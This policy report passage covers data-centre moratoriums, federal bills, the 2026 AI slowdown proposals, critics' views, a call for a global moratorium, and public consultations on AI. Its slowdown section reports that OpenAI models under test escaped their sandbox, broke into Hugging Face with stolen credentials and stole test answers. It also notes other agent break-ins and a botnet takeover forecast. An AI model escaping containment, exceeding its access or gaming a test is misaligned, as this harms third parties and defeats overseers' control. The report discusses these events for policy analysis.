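| Power | Requires a contract showing that the utility has enough capacity | The utility AEP Ohio refused new data centre connections until July 2025 |
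| Tax breaks | Repeals exemptions from sales or property tax | Virginia lost over $700 million in revenue to such exemptions in 2024 |
| Disclosure | Bans secrecy agreements with developers and requires monthly figures on water and electricity | Big Rapids Township, Michigan, forbids officials to sign secrecy agreements on matters of public interest |

The permit matters most in places without data centres. Many zoning codes allow a project "by right" if it fits the general rules for its area, so officials cannot attach conditions. Brennan and Finn recommend putting data centres in their own category, so that developers must prove a project suits the town's plans for water, energy and public health. The town could later revoke the permit. Brennan and Finn consider fines a weak substitute, since the fine for a violation in Benton County, Arkansas, is $1,000, even for the operator of a billion-dollar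 building.

Some of these powers belong to the state. In many states, for instance, a state sales tax exemption also cancels the local part of the tax, and a town cannot restore it.

### Project Blue in Tucson

In 2025 a developer proposed a data centre called Project Blue on county land outside Tucson, Arizona. It was for Amazon's cloud business, but secrecy agreements kept that from the public at first. Pima County's supervisors approved the sale of the land in June. The developer then asked Tucson to annex the site, which would have brought it city water.

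According to a projection the city published in July, the project would use an average of 283 million gallons of water a year, or about 23.6 million gallons a month. That is roughly three times the level at which AI Now would require a user to apply for its supply. Residents filled the public meetings, and on 6 August the city council unanimously rejected the annexation. Later that month Tucson adopted rules for large water users. An organiser described the campaign at the toolkit's launch, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Hosts Report Launch and Organizer Panel*. In September the county changed its policy so that secrecy agreements expire 90 days before a vote.

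The developer went ahead without the city, using a cooling design that needs far less water. Tucson's refusal to provide water protected its supply, but it could not stop a project that no longer needed the city's water. The county, which had controlled the land, had already sold it.

Groton had more success because it controlled the site. In June 2022 the town imposed a one-year pause on approving data centres larger than 5,000 square feet, and in 2023 it adopted its permanent size limit, which blocked a large project. Developers who expect a moratorium to end with workable rules may reasonably worry about this precedent.

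### Moratoriums and votes in 2026

*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that counties and towns have adopted most of the restrictions so far, but does not give a national total. The local restrictions include six-month moratoriums from 2025 in Coweta County, Georgia, and Prince George's County, Maryland. By July 2026, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict construction.

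Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, about the average demand of 16,000 American homes. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because legislators would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. The state did end its tax incentives for data centres.

New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July. In May, she had ruled out "a flat-out moratorium" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The legislature then passed a one-year pause, but Hochul acted on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order halts projects above 50 megawatts for a year while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air. The state had 30 applications pending. By October, the moratorium was central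 to her re-election campaign. In early December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to her desk (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

On 3 November, voters favoured limiting data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | Passed |
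| Partial bans, such as bans on large sites | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratoriums, all in Maine | 3 | Passed |
| Other limits or statements of opposition | 7 | Passed |
| Measures favouring data centres | 13 | Defeated |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Voters who were offered a permanent ban often voted for it, but these results do not measure national opinion, because measures reach the ballot where people have already organised. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and nine were not binding.

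AI Now can take little credit for this. An Indiana consumer group was calling for a statewide moratorium in October 2024, more than a year before the toolkit appeared, and residents usually start by opposing a particular site. AI Now contributed by collecting the rules that different places have tried and labelling them strong or weak. Local Progress (2026), a network of local elected officials, has since adapted the toolkit for its members.

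### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want a national halt to new data centres. They announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day, and it went to the Commerce Committee. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Republicans control both chambers, so the bill has little chance of passing this year.

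It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including projects already under construction. A site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

1. It develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size.
2. It can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very dense power supply (at least 20 kilowatts per rack of servers) or liquid cooling for its hardware.

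A 30-megawatt site that hosts ordinary websites on air-cooled, low-power racks could still expand, but not if it used liquid cooling, even if it ran no AI, because the second test depends only on equipment. This makes the rule easier to enforce, since an inspector can see the cooling pipes but not what the computers are calculating.

The halt has no end date. Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly lift it and that ensure all of the following:

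- The federal government approves AI products as safe and effective before their release.
- Government policies prevent job losses from AI, and the public shares in the wealth AI companies generate.
- New AI data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment.
- The communities affected can approve or reject each project.
- The projects receive no government subsidy and create union jobs.

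It is hard to see how any law could "ensure" that AI displaces no workers, so the conditions seem more like a political programme than a test of when to end the halt. But Congress would make that decision, whereas the 2025 statement on superintelligence did not say who would judge whether its conditions had been met.

The bill also combines arguments that had been separate in 2023. Its findings quote both the six-month pause letter and the superintelligence statement. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the moratorium as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI". Sanders therefore treats stopping construction as a way to slow the technology. AI Now wants a national moratorium to give states, towns and utility regulators time to write protections. It also wants any federal rules to leave stricter state and local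 ones in force, which the bill does not promise.

### The financial argument in the Senate

AI Now used different arguments before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. Its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, warned in *AI and the American Dream* that ordinary Americans would bear the losses if the construction boom failed. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend about $700 billion over the year.

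She described three ways this spending could spread risk. Companies increasingly borrow the money, sometimes through separate legal entities whose debts do not appear on the companies' balance sheets. AI companies also invest in and buy from one another, so one firm's failure could leave others unpaid. OpenAI alone had agreed to deals worth more than $1 trillion. Some of the lenders' money also comes from workers' savings. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania, for example, have invested in a fund that helped finance a Meta data centre in Louisiana.

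Myers West cited an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion in household wealth. That figure depends on revenue failing to catch up with spending, and she acknowledged that AI companies' revenue was growing quickly. She argued that even without a crash, households would suffer from higher prices and lost jobs. Her evidence included a rise of up to 267% in wholesale electricity prices near data centres over five years. This is the most extreme case, and household bills include many other costs.

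She asked Congress to investigate federal support for the industry, such as a $1 billion loan to reopen a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's data centres, and to stop what she called a bailout already under way. She did not ask for a moratorium. Her request suited a committee that oversees banks and has no say over planning permission. It also avoided the risks of a sudden national halt, which would leave lenders with half-finished buildings and could set off some of the losses she was warning about.

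### Competition with China

Opponents of a national halt argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. The Trump administration made a similar case for faster construction in its AI plan of July 2025, saying that China had rapidly expanded its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated.

The Sanders bill's export controls would bar American companies from sending chips or other computing hardware to AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. At first this would exclude almost every country, including close allies, because the United States itself has not passed such laws. The controls would slow construction abroad that depends on American hardware, but China could still use the chips it makes.

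The bill's findings also support its opponents' argument. The findings quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to support a slowdown, but both men made this conditional on other countries slowing down too, a condition that a halt in one country does not meet.

Myers West disputes that more data centres make the country stronger. She told the committee that AI was drawing capital away from manufacturing and other research, and that the market was making a "singular bet" on one technology. This is a serious argument about the wider economy, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the most capable AI will decide which country is stronger.

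### Jobs and tax revenue

Developers promise jobs and tax revenue, and a halt denies both to places that may have few other offers. This was the issue in Maine, where Mills wanted an exemption for a project at a former paper mill.

Brennan and Finn reply that a data centre can run with a few dozen employees after construction. They add that the few states to have calculated the return on their sales tax exemptions lost between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar. These figures come from a report by Good Jobs First, which campaigns against such subsidies, and they leave out property tax. The losses are a good reason to end the exemptions, but a weaker reason to refuse a developer who will pay full taxes. A town that has lost its main employer might reasonably want even a few dozen permanent jobs.

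### Whether a local halt slows AI

AI Now concedes that a local moratorium can push construction into the next county. Its main example is a project by Elon Musk's company xAI that met opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. Developers also prepare for refusals. The head of a large power company told investors in 2025 that developers submit applications for the same project in several places at once.

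Opponents can argue that local moratoriums are futile or that they endanger the country's lead over China, but the first argument weakens the second. If projects move elsewhere within the United States, local halts do not help China.

The amounts involved suggest that even a state can do little to slow AI by acting alone. New York's order halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Even if companies had planned to spend all of that in 2026, it would equal about 1.4% of what the four largest builders expected to spend that year. Training can also continue in existing data centres, and a company short of computing power can prioritise its newest model over other work.

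Many local halts together could matter more, because few sites have the space and available power that a frontier data centre needs. Each refusal therefore delays the developer, even if it eventually builds elsewhere. Myers West cited a Financial Times finding that 40% of the data centres planned for 2026 were behind schedule, but she did not say how much of the delay came from local opposition. To find out, researchers would have to follow rejected projects and record how many reappear, where, and how much later.

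## The slowdown proposals of 2026 and the call for a global moratorium

A county can block a new data centre, but it cannot control what a company trains in its existing ones. In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies began asking for a way to slow that training, and by September several of the companies' leaders said they agreed. Ethics organisations had long argued with an industry that showed little sign of holding back, and now had to decide how far to believe it.

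### The letter from inside the laboratories

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development in case that became necessary. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, possibly faster than people can understand or control. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause".

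Supporters of a slowdown turned to government because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Even if all the companies promised to slow down together, each would still have a reason to cheat, and none could see what the others were training. A neutral party would have to check all of them under the same rules.

The letter came soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to Nolan, two models, one newly released and one an internal prototype, were taking a cybersecurity test in a closed environment. They found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the internet, then used stolen credentials and other weaknesses to get into Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

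OpenAI deactivated the prototype. In its safety policy, the company promises to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk. Several outside experts thought the prototype might have reached that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

### From a resignation to the White House

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing attention to AI safety. Prominent researchers backed the warning, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). One was Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential AI safety paper with Amodei in 2016 and had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. He now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the near future,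 and announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

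1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

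Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, judged that none of the three steps would be much of a slowdown by itself.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Altman also matched Anthropic's pledge on outside evaluators, though critics doubted that the rest of the industry would go further (IBTimes UK, *Altman Matches Anthropic's AI Auditor Pledge While Musk Offers Three-Word Slowdown Backing*, 2026).

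On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to check whether they worked, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The text leaves open whether Congress should later turn the promises into law.

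The accord between the White House and major AI developers focused on audits rather than the speed of development. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, read it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

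### What the companies did

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thought that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely.

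He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic would hold back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

| Proposal | Action by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic had begun working with them; OpenAI had promised to follow |
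| Shared limits on the speed of progress | No agreement; Anthropic had delayed one training run |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and China had set up a hotline for AI incidents |
| Internal controls, auditors and board committees | Six companies had signed a voluntary accord |
| A federal law on frontier AI | No law; Amodei had published an outline |

Anthropic's delay is less than a quarter of the six months requested in the 2023 pause letter, and the company imposed it only on itself. Even so, no major laboratory did as much in response to that letter.

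The US government had already restricted AI companies more abruptly. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use it. These measures restricted access to the models, but the companies could still train new ones.

### Gebru and Khlaaf on the extinction claims

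Timnit Gebru did not think the companies had come to share her view. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused their leaders of marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She gave a fuller account in an interview with the Chinese news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026).

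Gebru told The Paper that there was nothing mysterious about the Hugging Face break-in. She said OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit security flaws and then tested them without properly isolating the test from the internet, so the models did what they had been trained to do. In her view, people should have been asking why the company's security was so poor, but they were discussing an escaped machine instead, which let the company avoid blame.

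She sees the same evasion in much smaller cases. If a chatbot tells a child something dangerous, its maker may argue that the chatbot said it, not the company. She and her co-authors made a similar argument about responsibility in their 2023 reply to the pause letter. She also thinks that talk of extinction has crowded out discussion of water use, stolen creative work and products that children find addictive.

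Other critics agree. Gebru's co-author Emily Bender told the BBC in May that the companies' warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war.

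Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also doubts the extinction claims but takes AI safety seriously as an engineering problem. According to the institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), she points to the field of risk assessment, which already has rigorous standards and methods. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power list the ways a particular system could fail, estimate how likely and how serious each failure would be, and add protections until the remaining risk is acceptable.

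Before a test like OpenAI's, such an engineer would ask what the model could reach if it got out, and would cut those connections. This requires no theory of superintelligence. Any list of possible failures will be incomplete, and the method is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to an aircraft because the same model may write software, advise patients and operate a computer.

### What the models do well and badly

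In the interview with The Paper, Gebru's best example of a faulty system was a US military AI system that, according to American media, wrongly identified an ordinary merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. A patrol crew was preparing to intercept and board the ship when an officer discovered that AI had written the report and that it was wrong.

Gebru argued that this shows chatbots are still "stochastic parrots", which produce fluent language without understanding it. She added that exaggerated claims about AI encourage people to use it for decisions like this one. This link between hype and a present harm is plausible, because an officer who has heard that a system is nearly all-knowing is more likely to trust its report.

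But the Hugging Face break-in is hard to explain as hype. Poor isolation may explain why the models could get out of the test, but not how they found a previously unknown flaw and combined it with others to reach another company's systems. Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion itself, so outsiders do not have to rely on OpenAI's word that it happened.

In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) notes that Anthropic also disclosed four break-ins by its own agents and Meta disclosed one. Writing in The Nation, a left-wing magazine, Futrelle urged readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. In a less alarming example of the models' skills, Anthropic reported in June that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code it added to its own software.

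Gebru and Amodei disagree about whether the agents at OpenAI were out of control. She says they followed their training, while he stresses that they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The harm to the owner of the hacked server is the same either way, and both accounts can be right. A model trained to find security flaws and get good marks may look for both in places its makers never intended.

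The evidence from 2026 supports Gebru's views on reliability and responsibility, but not her claim that the loss of control is a story the companies made up. A system that is skilled at breaking into networks is more dangerous if it also gets basic facts wrong.

None of this proves that extinction is likely. Amodei himself says that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. His botnet forecast and Christiano's warning are opinions.

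Gebru also told The Paper that she gives no weight to what people from these companies say, including those who have left. She wants them to publish papers with data and code that other researchers can check. This is the normal standard in science, and it is a good reason to doubt claims about models that no outsider has seen. But the companies own the data, so under this standard the public would learn about a dangerous model only after its maker chose to publish, unless outsiders could inspect models inside the companies.

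### Who the evaluators work for

Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide that access. Amodei's example was METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Gebru doubts that METR is independent. She told The Paper that METR's money comes from effective altruists, members of a movement that worries a great deal about existential risk. They include Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic. She also said that the evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to the same social circle, and that experienced cybersecurity specialists should do the evaluating.

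Shared funders and friends are a fair reason for the public to want a second opinion on an evaluator's findings, even though they do not make those findings wrong. A mixed team could help, since security engineers might notice weak isolation that specialists in AI behaviour overlook.

Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Bank supervisors, however, answer to a public authority that can demand documents and impose penalties. An evaluator invited by a company depends on that company's goodwill. A government could instead assign and pay the evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors.

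The White House accord is weaker in this respect. It leaves each company to find its own auditor, and the findings go to the company's board.

### Three complaints of regulatory capture

Gebru called the whole episode regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. She told The Paper that executives who warn that their models are too powerful are really telling the government to keep such models away from their competitors and to leave their own work alone. When the White House announced self-regulation, she said the companies had wanted exactly this and called the signing a performance.

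David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same accusation for the opposite purpose. Berkowitz reports that he was among several influential Silicon Valley figures who warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He suspects the companies of wanting regulation that would hold back their rivals, while Gebru suspects them of wanting to escape regulation that would hold them responsible.

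In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, asked for strict regulation but warned lawmakers not to undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies. Expensive licences could do both, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for them more easily than a university or start-up can.

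Sacks's version of these accusations applies best to Amodei's plan for shared speed limits. A legal limit would tend to protect whoever was ahead when it began, and Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but he called some forms of it "legally challenging". Competition law is probably the main obstacle, since it generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to produce less. An exemption would be valuable to the companies that received it, even if it also made the technology safer.

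There is some evidence against this reading. Companies trailing Anthropic also endorsed the plan, though they had the most to lose from a rule that locked in each company's position. Anthropic also delayed a training run before any law required it, as Sacks had challenged it to do. But the delay was only six weeks, a small sacrifice for a company in the lead.

Gebru's version applies better to the accord, because a voluntary promise cannot keep competitors out but can reduce the pressure for a law. Members of Congress had been begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown under rules set by others.

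Gebru went too far in saying that Trump had given the companies the privilege of regulating themselves, if she meant that they no longer had to answer to existing law. The accord did not change any statute, and news of the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and others came the day after the signing.

She also suspected that the companies were using safety as an excuse to postpone share sales they were not ready for. This could be true of OpenAI, since Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work. It fits Anthropic badly, because the company was preparing its own share sale while Amodei called for a slowdown.

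### Liability under existing law

Gebru's alternative is to make companies "liable through existing laws", with courts and regulators treating an AI product like any other. A company that misled customers about what its system could do, or sold it for an unsuitable purpose, would be responsible for the consequences. In the case of the merchant ship, Gebru would also hold the users responsible if they acted on intelligence they had not checked.

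This approach does not depend on forecasts. A judge can decide whether OpenAI was negligent towards Hugging Face without having an opinion on superintelligence, and nobody has to define frontier AI first. It also covers old and cheap systems, which a slowdown of new models would not affect.

A weakness of liability is that courts usually act after the harm. The victim also has to know that AI was involved and be able to prove it, which was the difficulty for job applicants in New York. For the largest dangers, money may not be enough. Amodei thinks a botnet could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few companies could pay that, and the threat of a bill too large to pay gives a company little extra reason to be careful. Liability would therefore work well for a biased hiring tool or a careless security test but poorly for a disaster.

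Gebru told The Paper that she supports leaving enough time for thorough testing, but she objects to the phrase "slowing AI" because it implies that giant models in giant data centres are the only possible future. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for specific tasks. When the companies building giant models propose to slow down, she asks whether they mean the same thing as she does.

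### An outside authority without a halt

Some critics of the companies think the danger is real and that neither promises nor lawsuits are enough. Greer said the public should not trust the industry's leaders but "should take them seriously that the technology they are building is dangerous". She wanted Congress to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities most affected, and to write rules that dealt with past as well as future harm.

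Karpf, who has spent years analysing the writings of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, but disagrees about who should act on it. He thinks the sensible response to Amodei's essay is to take away some of the power that people like Amodei now hold, because regulation can change which uses of a technology make money.

An independent regulator could choose the auditors, see their findings without the company's permission and stop a release, none of which the accord provides for. But it would need staff who understand the models, and many such people work for the companies or have friends there. Gebru's objection to METR would also apply to a regulator that hired the same people, though the regulator could at least set rules on conflicts of interest.

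The industry could still capture a regulator, and Greer's warning about entrenching the largest companies also applies. Gradual regulation leaves the models on sale while officials write the rules, as the delays to the EU's AI Act showed.

### The call for a global moratorium

On the day of the White House signing, another group of civil society organisations called for a global moratorium, a far stronger measure than a regulator. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* reports more than 60 supporters. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reprints their joint statement.

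They want an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI. By this they mean any advanced or autonomous model that could harm people severely or on a wide scale. They address separate demands to three groups:

- Governments should impose the moratorium, which would also cover financing, and begin negotiating a binding international agreement.
- AI companies should stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models at once, and cooperate with independent regulators and assessors.
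- Investors should pause funding for frontier AI, disclose how much they have invested in it, and press the companies they own to stop.

The halt would last until five conditions were met:

1. Independent assessors examine advanced and autonomous models against international safety and human rights standards before release, and certify that people can contain them and shut them down.
2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and what they did about them.
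3. Companies have a legal duty to find, prevent and deal with harm to people and the environment throughout the supply chain, and both companies and executives face civil and criminal liability.
4. Governments prohibit systems with capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun human control.
5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

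The third condition includes Gebru's main demand, liability, but adds new criminal penalties. The fourth resembles a demand in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The signatories have therefore combined ideas from both sides of the 2023 argument in their conditions for restarting work.

The signatories describe their fields as digital and labour rights, corporate accountability, gender and racial justice, education, the environment and civil liberties. They do not mention building, testing or auditing AI. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, joined alongside other members of IFEX, an international network that defends freedom of expression. This suggests that the coalition consists mostly of general rights groups, with AI ethics organisations at most a minority. Rights groups are used to asking for bans on weapons or spyware, and their reputations are less tied than those of AI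 ethics organisations to earlier arguments about whether AI is as powerful as its makers say.

They cite experts who warn of an existential threat to humanity, language that would probably have made Gebru uncomfortable. The next day, the Business and Human Rights Centre published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

### Why a present-harms group might want a halt

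In 2023, many ethics organisations considered a pause in training irrelevant to people whom existing systems were already harming. The joint statement's signatories reply that fast development also makes those harms worse. They list mass fraud, surveillance, weapons, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. They also argue that companies "return to accelerated development" after each warning while governments keep discussing rules.

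The timing of earlier reforms supports the slowdown proposals. New York City took about two years to start enforcing its hiring law after passing it, and the EU's impact assessments have been pending since 2021. If companies release a more capable model every few months, each rule will take effect after the product it was written for has been replaced. A halt would allow rules to take effect while the products they cover are still current.

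A moratorium would do less about harms that existing models can already cause. Police forces already have facial recognition, and fraudsters can go on using software they have downloaded. But the signatories want to stop deployment and sale as well as development, so their moratorium would cover more of the current market than the 2023 letter, which left existing products alone.

### Who decides what is frontier AI

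The signatories' definition depends on the harm a model could do, and people will disagree about that. Suppose a criminal gang uses a small, two-year-old model to make thousands of convincing phone calls to pensioners. The model is far from the frontier in the usual sense, but it works autonomously and causes widespread harm, so a strict reader would include it. The ban would then also cover customer service software built on the same model, which would greatly surprise the company selling it.

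Someone therefore has to decide which models the halt covers, but the signatories do not say who. They want regulators to certify models before the halt ends, but it is supposed to begin immediately, before most countries have such a regulator or the international standards it would apply. Governments would have to make a provisional decision.

They could name particular models, as US officials did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. This is quick, and companies know exactly which models are restricted. However, Nolan says the process behind those restrictions had few rules and little transparency, and officials could use the same discretion to favour one company over another.

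The order of the conditions causes another problem. Assessors are supposed to examine models before release, but companies cannot develop models during the moratorium, so the first models assessed would have to be existing ones. That could be a sensible place to start, since people use those models, but the statement does not explicitly say to begin with them.

Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause was that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He now thinks researchers could use a year or two to study current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Whether they could do so during the moratorium depends on what counts as development. The moratorium would presumably allow them to test a finished model for hidden faults, but it might not allow them to retrain the model to remove those faults.

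### How anyone would check

Some parts of the halt the signatories call for are easy to check, and others are very hard. When a company stops selling a model, its customers notice within minutes, as Anthropic's did in the summer. Training a new model in private leaves much less evidence outside the company, apart from the large data centre it needs.

In the July letter, more than 1,200 people who work on these systems said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. If there are no tools to verify a slowdown, there are none to verify a worldwide stop either. A complete halt would be easier to check in one respect, though, because an inspector would only have to find out whether a large training run was taking place, not whether it was going too fast. Embedded evaluators could report on that, and a treaty could give them the legal powers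 that the evaluators invited by Anthropic lack.

A treaty would also need China to join. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt in September. Amodei believes democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. The signatories avoid this limit by asking for a global moratorium from the start, but if they mean "immediate" literally, governments would have to stop their own companies before they knew whether China would join.

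Investors, like the companies, could act without waiting for a new law, treaty or inspector. A pension fund can already publish its holdings in AI companies and vote its shares. If it sells the shares instead, the buyer may care less about the risks than the fund did.

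## Who is heard: consultations, access and money

A global moratorium would require governments to act on what outside groups tell them. Governments ask for public comment on AI, but the few systematic studies have found little sign that those comments change policy.

### Three government consultations

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations that Australia, the United States and Colombia ran in 2023 and 2024. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, Colombia about a national plan for adopting AI ethically, and the United States about "open" models, which anyone can download and modify. The table groups the respondents whose comments were public.

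| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public responses | 447 | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities, research bodies and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profit organisations | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Government bodies | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Colombia asked respondents to its consultation which sector they worked in, so a professor replying as an individual was probably counted under academia. Even so, only three of the 73 responses came from civil society organisations.

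None of the governments made it easy for newcomers to take part. The US request had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Colombia allowed just over a week for comments and did not attach its draft plan to the call. It published the final plan six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones, but it had not marked any changes.

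The Australian government made more effort to consult, taking submissions for two months and holding roundtables and an online town hall, with 549 attendances in all. Its interim response matched public concerns to planned measures and named some of the people and organisations that had raised those concerns. After submitters urged specialist oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group.

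Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. All three reached the third of seven steps, "acknowledge", but not the fourth, "responsive". This seems harsh on Australia, whose expert group was at least a response. But officials can quote comments that support what they already intended to do, and readers cannot tell from a published reply whether the consultation changed what officials did.

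### Access, voice and influence

Claims about an organisation's importance often conflate access, voice and influence. An organisation has access when officials invite it in, voice when they cite it, and influence when it changes the text they adopt.

Access is the easiest to prove, because guest lists and hearing records are often public. The AI Now Institute, for example, announced testimony to a Senate committee and a House subcommittee in June 2026. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) also measures access by scoring countries on their formal mechanisms for including civil society in AI policy.

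Evidence of who is heard comes from footnotes, speeches and official replies. It can mislead, because people may cite a work for purposes its authors reject, as happened when the 2023 pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*.

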